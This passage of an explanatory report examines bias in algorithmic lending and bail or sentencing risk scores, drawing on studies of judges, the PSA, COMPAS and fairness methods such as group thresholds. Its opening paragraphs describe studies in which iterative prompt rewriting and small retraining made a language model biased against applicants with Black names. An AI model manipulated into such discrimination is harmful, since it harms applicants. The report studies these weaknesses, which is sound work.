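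Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. They calculated the average difference between the numbers for Black and white names, and found that it grew from layer to layer even though the decisions were equal. Adding a multiple of this difference to the numbers in a middle layer reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. Shifting the numbers in one racial direction had a much stronger effect than shifting them in the other, but the stronger direction differed between Gemma 3 and Alibaba's model.

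The multiples tested went up to 40, so this shows the effect the racial information could have if somebody amplified it, not its effect in an ordinary application. Two other tests are more worrying in practice. In one, another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and made Gemma 3 biased against applicants with Black names without explicitly asking for bias. In the other, retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, a tiny part of the model, made it consistently biased. A bank that tested a model and then changed its prompt or retrained it would therefore need to test it again.

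### When lenders make the same mistakes

A mistaken refusal does less harm if another lender is willing to lend. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 30% of reliable borrowers with thin credit files. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% of these borrowers are refused by all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose all three switch to the same, more accurate model, which wrongly refuses 20%. Each lender makes fewer mistakes, but all three now refuse the same 20% of these borrowers.

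Real lenders fall between these extremes. They often buy the same credit scores and reports, and may come to rely on the same few language models. But they set their own cut-offs and collect some information themselves.

Competition may also keep lenders from becoming too alike. *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025) models a credit market in which lenders can pay for technology that makes them less likely to reject good borrowers or accept bad ones. The lenders start out identical but end up differing in how accurately they screen. The market splits into segments by how hard borrowers are to assess, and interest rates follow a "hockey stick" pattern instead of changing evenly.

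The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often real lenders refuse the same people. Differences in accuracy would also do little to protect someone with a thin credit file if every lender started from the same credit report.

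## Do risk scores predict better and more evenly than judges?

Risk scores probably predict better than most bail judges, but the largest estimates of their advantage come from a formula more sophisticated than those in use. It is less clear that scores treat racial groups more evenly. In New York City, a conventional score would have treated them almost as unequally as the judges did.

### How accurate are the tools?

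Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the main reviews of how well court tools predict. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Fazel and colleagues (2022) examined nine tools used in sentencing, whose AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. The range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, so small samples may account for some of the extreme results.

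An AUC describes how well a score ranks pairs of people, but a judge decides about one defendant at a time. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, and a court flags the 200 with the highest scores. Flagging 200 at random would catch about 40 of those who would miss court. A score with an AUC of 0.64 would catch about 65, and one with an AUC of 0.73 about 85. These two estimates assume that scores form bell curves of equal width in both groups, those who would miss court and those who would not. Even with an AUC of 0.73, the top of the range, about 115 of the 200 flagged people would have come to court. The score is useful for sorting many cases, but a high score leaves a lot of doubt about any one person.

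More flexible models have changed this only slightly. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* cites a review in which 12 machine-learning models for predicting reoffending had an average AUC of 0.74. The paper's own model reached 0.85, but for young people in a treatment trial.

Few of these studies report calibration, although a judge told that a defendant has a 40% risk needs to know whether that figure is right. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools were generally about equally accurate across racial groups, but three of their 11 studies reported lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The studies mostly judged fairness by predictive parity, so they could have missed unequal error rates of the kind ProPublica found.

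### Untrained people against COMPAS

In an experiment Dressel and Farid published in 2018, people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants, with facts such as age and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS. Critics of the tool often repeat this result without qualification. *Psychological AI*, for example, states that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

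But Dressel and Farid told participants immediately whether each answer was right. Lin and colleagues (2020) showed that people predicted considerably worse without this feedback, and Biswas and colleagues (2020) also found lower accuracy without it. With feedback, participants can learn how common reoffending is and adjust their guesses. Bail judges get little such feedback. They may learn of a missed hearing months later, if at all, and nobody can tell them how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

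The participants' task was also easier because they read only a few relevant facts in a standard format. Judges have to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's demeanour, and they may not use all the relevant facts they have. In Dhami and Ayton's (2001) experiment on bail decisions, a rule that used only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore a reason to doubt that COMPAS is a powerful predictor, but it is weak evidence about how well judges predict.

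### The New York simulation

Real judges are harder to compare with a score because they do not write down their predictions. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may think jail is too harsh for the charge. Researchers also cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. The law limits the judge's task in these decisions to predicting how a defendant would behave if released. They used New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on release. Their model combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

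To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on the fact that lenient and strict judges in New York see similar defendants. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can have the model choose ten of them to jail without guessing what any jailed person would have done. If six of those ten missed court, the model's 80 releases include 12 people who missed court, three fewer than the strict judge's.

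Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a court that followed the model for every defendant. Such a court could have cut crime, which here mainly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A 41.9% cut would take a court from jailing 26 of every 100 defendants to jailing about 15.

The judges' errors followed a pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were less likely to release people as predicted risk rose, but that this relationship flattened among the riskiest defendants. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

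A second model, trained to imitate the judges rather than to predict misconduct, also did better than the judges. It copies their usual habits but not their inconsistency from case to case, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their errors. This is good evidence for the value of consistency, the first of the four claims behind the assumption that machines are objective.

The headline figures depend on several assumptions:

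- The court follows the model in every case.
- Judges have no legitimate aim apart from preventing the misconduct that the researchers measured. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether sympathy for people with jobs or spouses could explain the results, and found that it could not.
- People whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved roughly as their records suggest. These defendants may have been riskier in ways that only the judge could see, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them.

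The simulation also tested a model built for research, while most courts use short point-based checklists. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who both worked on the New York study, later warned that some algorithms were no more accurate than judges in practice, and that some had done harm. An analysis of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more errors and more unnecessary cash bail than judges' decisions did.

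### Mistakes that a judge's values cannot explain

The New York judges may have had different priorities from the researchers, or known things that the records left out. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for prediction mistakes that allows for both possibilities.

A judge who predicts accurately should release people whose risk is below some limit and detain those above it. Information only the judge has may change who falls below the limit, but the people released should still be no riskier on average than the people detained. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from the riskiest tenth of defendants miss court, while at most 25% of those detained from the safest tenth would have done so (invented figures). No single limit can explain both decisions. An accurate judge could still set a stricter limit for some groups, such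 as older defendants, so the test compares people only within the same category of age and race.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, who heard 243,118 cases. Twelve failed when preferences could depend on race and age. With so many tests, some judges would fail by chance, and after correcting for this, five (20%) still failed. When preferences could instead depend on race and the seriousness of the charge, eight failed.

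These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Their largest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge's decisions about defendants in the middle of the range passed the test.

This result is more cautious than the simulation's because it counts only mistakes that no private information could justify. The test still requires the researchers to specify which traits may affect a judge's preferences. For example, if a judge was lenient towards married defendants, and those defendants were also more likely to miss court, the test could count that preference as an error.

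Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated using a statistical rule in place of the judges who failed. The rule did better for most of the weights they gave to avoiding a needless detention, but for a middle range of weights it was either no better than the judges or worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that the case for replacing every judge depended even more on the weight chosen. A court that wanted to use a score for only some defendants would have the most to gain by using it for those at the highest and lowest risk.

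### When judges overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges with a tool that a court was using. It covered 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a points-based score with a recommendation. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

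A judge might overrule a score only to release more people, which doesn't mean the judge predicts poorly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by extending the trend across lenient and strict judges, much as Arnold and colleagues did for New York.

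About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, a share that Angelova and colleagues also report in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants, an increase of 15%. The result also held for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, so the judges were probably not just worried about a different kind of misconduct.

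An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of one point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point difference between the two rates.

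The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and they used the facts in the score in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information:

- Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct.
- Better judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim. These facts did predict misconduct.
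- Better judges set money bail less often, and more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim.
- Weaker judges released fewer people just after a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while that of the better judges hardly changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference.

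These comparisons are only suggestive, because few judges beat the score and the estimates for individual judges are imprecise. But skill seemed to persist, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. A court might therefore do better by learning which judges' overrides are reliable than by giving every judge the same freedom to override the score.

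### Are scores more even-handed?

Judges set a fairly low standard of racial equality for risk scores to meet. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that New York judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. They then estimated how much of this gap remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

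Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and researchers estimate, by comparing lenient and strict judges, that 70 of the white defendants and 60 of the Black defendants would commit no misconduct.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit no misconduct | 70 | 60 |
| Released, no misconduct | 56 (80%) | 45 (75%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 30 | 40 |
| Released, misconduct | 18 (60%) | 22 (55%) |
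| All released | 74 | 67 |

The overall gap is seven points, but it is five between people with the same potential for misconduct. The other two points arise because a larger share of the Black defendants would commit misconduct.

In the real data, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62%) remained. Arnold and colleagues call this part disparate impact because it measures unequal results regardless of the judge's motive. It was still 3.5 points when they also compared people with similar charges and criminal records. They estimate that 87% of the judges treated Black defendants worse in this sense, and that the gap was larger among stricter judges. Both prejudice and group differences in risk seem to have contributed.

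The 4.2 points are 5% to 6% of the white release rate. That is close to the 5% gap that the same economists later estimated for their conventional New York score, so replacing the judges with that score would have done little to reduce inequality by this measure. Neither figure measures bias in policing.

Other tests of risk scores have had mixed results. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) tested an experimental tool on 175,000 New York defendants. Like COMPAS, the tool was similarly accurate across races but more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk. In the New York simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model could reduce crime or detention while narrowing racial disparities. That result shows what a court could achieve if it chose a rule partly to narrow disparities, which was not an aim of the Center's tool.

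Angelova and colleagues estimated that only about a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a smaller gap than the score between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges who predicted better than the score also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy to treat defendants more equally.

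## What happens when judges are given the scores?

Judges who see risk scores change some of their decisions, but usually fewer than the tools' supporters expected. In a randomized trial in Wisconsin, seeing the score did not measurably reduce judges' mistakes. In Kentucky and Virginia, lenient recommendations helped white defendants more than Black defendants, but a review of 21 studies found little sign that scores make racial gaps worse. A score's fairness does not carry through to decisions if judges follow the score for some people and ignore it for others.

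### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In 2017 a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, began showing the PSA to the judge in some bail hearings but not others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

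The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. (Cash bail is not the same as detention, since some people pay it and go home.) The interim results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year of the trial, each followed for 12 months:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
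| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it slightly more often, but they set cash bail about as often as before, and defendants behaved much the same.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used these cases to test whether the PSA reduced mistakes. They counted two kinds: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or had a new arrest, and setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because case numbers decided who got the PSA, the share of people who would have caused no trouble should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of them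 in one group, the judge must have set needless cash bail for fewer. The unknown share cancels out:

change in mistakes = change in share released with a bad outcome − change in share released without one

Without the PSA, 23.1% of all defendants got a signature bond and missed court, and 51.6% got one and came to court. With the PSA, the figures were 23.3% and 51.1%. Mistakes therefore rose by 0.2 + 0.6, or about 0.8 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for this or any other outcome. But with fewer than 2,000 cases, the margin of error on the 0.8-point rise is roughly seven points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

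The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could put limits on how well it would have done. In 195 of the cases without the PSA, it would have recommended cash bail for someone the judge released on a signature bond, and the researchers knew how those people behaved. In another 89 cases, the PSA would have recommended a signature bond where the judge set cash bail, so the researchers had to allow for every possible outcome. They still concluded that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent arrests, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse.

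That result is stronger evidence against the county's recommendations than against the scores, because a more lenient table of release conditions would have produced fewer cash bail recommendations from the same scores. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations were probably too severe unless the county considered a new crime or a missed hearing very harmful.

They also found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions but may have widened the difference between men and women. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

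| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |
| White women | 21% | 21% |
| Non-white women | 21% | 8% |

The fall for non-white women, from 17 out of 81 people to 6 out of 73, is large but based on small numbers. Imai and colleagues treat the result for women as only suggestive.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Kentucky gave its judges risk scores for years before it recommended how to use them. A pretrial officer would phone the judge within a day of the arrest, describe the case and might mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, House Bill 463 required officers to report the risk level and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short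 as "flight risk".

The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared the low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% in the low- and moderate-risk group, and there was no similar rise in the high-risk group. Judges still set money bail for about half the people the law recommended releasing without it.

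Judges seem to have responded mostly to the recommendation, not to new information about risk. Albright compared defendants who scored 13 and 14 on a 24-point scale, on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, being rated moderate instead of high risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points, and afterward by 12.7. The recommendation can account for all or nearly all of the extra 6.2 points. A little of the increase may have come from judges considering the risk level more often, since they had probably done so in only about 80% of cases before the law required it. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in such borderline cases.

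Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, an elected judge can point out that the legislature advised the release. The data fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure judges' motives.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same law, found that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the two studies are compatible. Judges may have followed the recommendations for a couple of years and then returned to their old habits.

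White defendants benefited more from the law. In Albright's 2024 draft, the law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants at low or moderate risk and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated the two groups about equally before. Under the law, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If every judge had followed the recommendations, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

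Individual judges do not seem to have favored white defendants much. Most of the difference came from how much judges in different counties responded to the scores. Suppose a judge in a mostly white county sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and starts granting lenient bail 20 percentage points more often to both groups. A judge elsewhere sees 600 white and 400 Black defendants and starts granting it 5 points more often to both. Across the two counties, the rate of lenient bail rises by 14 points for white defendants and 7 points for Black defendants.

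The pattern in Kentucky was similar. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less, perhaps because they expected more criticism for leniency. But rural judges also behaved differently from urban ones, as Stevenson's study had found, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Albright's 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main text, so these results deserve more caution than the main finding.

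### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing to pick out people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offenses who could safely get probation or another alternative to jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable benefit in public safety or incarceration rates.

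Judges overrode 57% of the tool's recommendations for an alternative punishment and 27% of its recommendations against one, according to the study's figures, as quoted in David Hausman's law article *Risk Assessment as Policy*. Stevenson and Doleac found a pattern in these overrides, which suggests that judges had aims besides preventing reoffending.

One of these aims is probably leniency toward young people, whom the tool scores as higher risk. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, judges who strictly followed the tool would have reduced incarceration but given young people longer sentences. In a 2019 draft, they also estimated that racial disparities might have grown slightly, although the largest change would have been for defendants under 23.

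A second study of Virginia is more favorable to the tool but more critical of the judges. Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher, and two co-authors examined more than 50,000 convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). Recommendations for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. This does not necessarily contradict Stevenson and Doleac, because total incarceration could stay the same if judges became harsher toward people with high scores.

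Ho found that the recommendations made sentences for men and women more equal, the opposite of what the Wisconsin trial suggested. But judges refused the recommended alternatives more often for low-risk Black offenders. As a result, Black offenders got alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders and received jail terms about a month longer. This bias arises when judges decide whether to trust the score, so an audit that compared only scores with outcomes would miss it.

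Ho also concluded that following the tool reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed them instead. Tulane University presents this as evidence that judges should follow the tool more often, but the comparison does not show that jail caused the difference. Judges may jail people who worry them for reasons the score leaves out. Suppose judges sentence 1,000 low-scoring people, and the sentence has no effect on whether they reoffend. The judges give probation to 700 who have a 14% chance of reoffending and jail 300 who have no stable home and a 26% chance. About the same gap would appear, but giving all 1,000 probation would not reduce reoffending. In that case, the figures would be evidence that judges sometimes recognize risks the score misses.

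### Racial gaps before and after adoption

The most encouraging figures on race come from the federal courts. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, studied 653,643 cases between October 2004 and March 2024 in which a pretrial officer advised a magistrate judge whether to detain or release the defendant. In 2004 officers were 68% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones, and by 2024 they were 17% more likely. The study reports this as a 75% fall in disparity, although the ratio between the two recommendation rates fell only from 1.68 to 1.17.

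During this period officers began using a risk tool called the Pretrial Risk Assessment, but a fall in disparity after a court adopts a tool may have other causes. If the ratio were falling by 0.02 a year regardless, and a court adopted a useless tool halfway through a ten-year period, the average ratio would still be 0.10 lower in the five years after adoption than in the five years before.

Lowenkamp and colleagues used a stronger version of the before-and-after design, called an interrupted time series. They fitted one trend line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after, then looked for a sudden jump or a change of slope. They chose October 2011, when officers first completed the assessment before the hearing in more than half of cases. The ratio had been rising slightly until then, but it dropped by about 0.08 and kept falling. Neither its level nor its slope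 changed significantly again in July 2014, when completing the assessment became part of officers' official workload.

A steady trend cannot explain a break like that, but some other event in 2011 could. Every district got the tool, so there were no federal courts without it for comparison. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.157. The gap between Black and white imprisonment rates in state prisons fell by an estimated 40% between 2000 and 2020, which suggests that broader changes were under way. Lowenkamp and colleagues say plainly that their results are not evidence that the tool caused the decline. (Lowenkamp helped develop it and works for the federal courts' administrative office.)

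Rising detention can also lower the ratio between Black and white detention recommendations without narrowing the gap in percentage points. If officers recommend detention for 45% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants, the ratio is 1.5. If both figures rise by 30 points, the ratio falls to 1.25, but the gap is still 15 points and more people of both races are in jail. Federal detention did rise over the period, and more than two-thirds of federal defendants are now detained. The break in 2011 remained when the researchers adjusted for the detention rate and the mix of charges, so rising detention is unlikely to explain all of it. The study measured officers' recommendations, not judges' decisions, although the two agree 87% of the time.

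Results have differed elsewhere. Pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after it adopted a tool but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, according to an opinion article in The Hill. New Jersey overhauled its bail law at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison there can't separate the tool's effect from the law's other effects.

In 2024, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent reviewed 21 studies of risk tools and racial or ethnic disparity. Most of the evidence indicated that the tools did not lead to harsher treatment of minority defendants, and more than a third of the articles found that existing disparities shrank, according to a summary by Policy Research Associates. The reviewers concluded that tools "can contribute to reductions in disparities" but asked for more rigorous research.

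This is a fair answer to critics who say that scores always make racial inequality worse, but it is less reassuring about any particular court. Most of the studies concern short pretrial tools, so they provide little evidence about sentencing, where Ho found Black offenders at a disadvantage. An average across courts could also hide results like Kentucky's. A finding that disparities did not grow means only that decisions by judges with scores were no more unequal than decisions by judges without them.

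### Why judges follow some scores and not others

Judges rarely accept or reject a tool outright. The researcher Sino Esthappan found that they use scores selectively, because of what TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) calls "deeply human factors". A judge who already wants to release someone can cite a low score as justification, and one who wants to detain that person can say the score omits something important. Used this way, the score affects only how the judge explains the decision. Some of these overrides may be wise, but in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, most judges did worse than the score when they overruled it.

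How freely people override a score depends on their position. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains immigrants, also uses a risk tool. Hausman found that ICE officers almost never released someone the tool recommended detaining, and suggests that they may lack the independence to disagree. Judges have that independence, but an elected judge still risks more by overriding a recommendation to detain than one to release, because only a released person can commit a widely reported crime.

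Seeing a score may also change how much weight people give to risk. Judges deciding bail are supposed to balance risk against other considerations, such as the presumption of innocence and the harm jail does to a family. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public who saw a risk score became more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding whom to detain. Suppose the average risk is 30% in one group and 20% in another, and a judge's chance of detaining someone rises by one percentage point for each point of risk. Detention rates will then differ by 10 points. If seeing a score makes the judge twice as sensitive to risk, the gap grows to 20 points, even if the score is accurate and the judge applies the same standard to everyone.

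Green and Chen's participants were also poor at judging when to trust the score. They could not tell how accurate it was or how accurate they were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. They had no legal training and nobody's liberty was at stake, so judges may behave differently. But judges get too little feedback to learn easily when to trust a score.

Judges and defense lawyers sometimes do not use the tools they are given. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss describes how judges in Pennsylvania resisted a risk tool intended for sentencing, and argues that such tools consume resources without having shown practical benefits. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy, Stevenson and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand,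 and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

In interviews, the lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had about their clients, even though it predicted better. Some were also less willing to use it because of ethical questions about how to design the algorithm.

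## Can a score be made fairer, and at what cost?

Developers can usually shrink a particular gap between groups, and the first reductions often do little harm to profit or public safety. Closing the gap completely can cost a lender much of its profit, or lead a court to release riskier people in place of safer ones. The size of these harms depends partly on how reliable the recorded outcomes are. A rule that gives a group more loans can also leave its members worse off.

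### Three places to intervene

To make a score fairer, a developer can change the data, the training objective or the output. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes methods of each kind.

One way to change the data is reweighing, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers from each of two groups, and 80 repaid in the first group but only 60 in the second. If repayment were unrelated to group, 70 borrowers in each would have repaid. The developer therefore counts each repaid loan in the second group as 70/60, or about 1.17 loans, and each default there as 30/40, or 0.75. In the first group, a repaid loan counts as 0.875 and a default as 1.5. Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 70%. This corrects the difference if it came from biased records, but if the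 difference was real, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to understate risk in the second group.

Developers can also relabel some past outcomes or remove inputs that correlate strongly with race. Arnold and colleagues' corrected bail score is a similar repair that adjusts each input by race.

A change to the training objective adds a penalty for unfairness:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

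The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one model has an error of 20% and a gap of 15 percentage points, while another has an error of 21% and a gap of 5 points. If λ is zero, the first model has the lower total loss. If λ is 0.2, the total loss, which is the error plus λ times the gap, is 0.23 for the first model and 0.22 for the second, so the developer would choose the second. Wu and colleagues prefer a constraint with some tolerance, because exact equality may be impossible or may reduce accuracy needlessly. The developer would minimize error while keeping groups' false negative rates within, say, 5 percentage points of each other.

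Another training method, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the second predicts correctly. In the Southern European lending data, Alcarva found that this raised the marginalized group's approval rate to 84% of the rate for other applicants. The AUC was 0.765, still higher than the 0.734 of ordinary logistic regression.

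Changing the output is simplest, because the developer can leave the model unchanged. A lender might set a different threshold for each group, or change only borderline decisions, approving applicants from the disadvantaged group and refusing those from the other.

### Group thresholds, worked through

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose group thresholds that meet a fairness criterion with the least loss to the decision-maker. They proposed two criteria, equalized odds and the weaker equal opportunity. In lending, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. If a refusal counts as a high-risk flag, this means that false positive rates must be equal across groups.

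Their example is a lender that profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of repaying. Suppose it earns $180 on a repaid loan and loses $820 on a default, and has these applicants (the groups are invented):

| Score | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 600 | 200 | $80 |
| Medium | 80% | 50 | 150 | −$20 |
| Low | 40% | 350 | 250 | −$420 |

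With a single threshold, the bank lends only to people with high scores and expects to earn $64,000. It approves 75% of the people in group A who would repay (540 of 720), but only 45% of those in group B (180 of 400).

To meet equal opportunity, the bank also lends to people with medium scores in group B. That adds 120 people who will repay and raises group B's rate to 75%. The bank loses $3,000 on these loans, so its expected profit falls to $61,000, or 95% of the maximum. It could instead have refused more good borrowers in group A, but that would have cost more.

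Equalized odds also requires the bank to approve the same share of people who will default in each group. That share is now 21% in group A (60 of 280) and 25% in group B (50 of 200). The score separates good risks from bad ones less well in group B, so the bank cannot get down to 21% there without refusing more people who would repay. The cheapest solution is to make its decisions worse in group A, by refusing eight randomly chosen people with high scores and lending to 18 with low scores. The bank then approves 75% of the people who will repay and 25% of those who will default in both groups, but this last step lowers profit to $52,800 and benefits nobody in group B.

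Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They compared each rule with the most profitable one, which sets a separate threshold for each group without regard to fairness:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
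| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures illustrate the method better than they predict a real lender's losses, because Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell seriously behind on any account. At a score of 620, about 18% of people fell that far behind on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity rightly puts the cost of a lender's uncertainty on the lender. Otherwise, a profit-seeking lender has little reason to improve a score that works badly for a small group, since the refused applicants bear most of the harm. Under equal opportunity, the lender can save money by collecting better information. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better data first and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

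The method also cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for race, score and repayment. In one, the score uses a stand-in for race, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which differs by race but directly affects repayment. Any test based only on those statistics must give the same result for both scores, even though many people would object to the first and accept the second.

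### The cost in Broward County

In criminal justice, making a risk score fairer may increase violent crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated this effect for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model, which did not use race as an input, to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then simulated a court that detained the riskiest 30% of defendants, about the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence.

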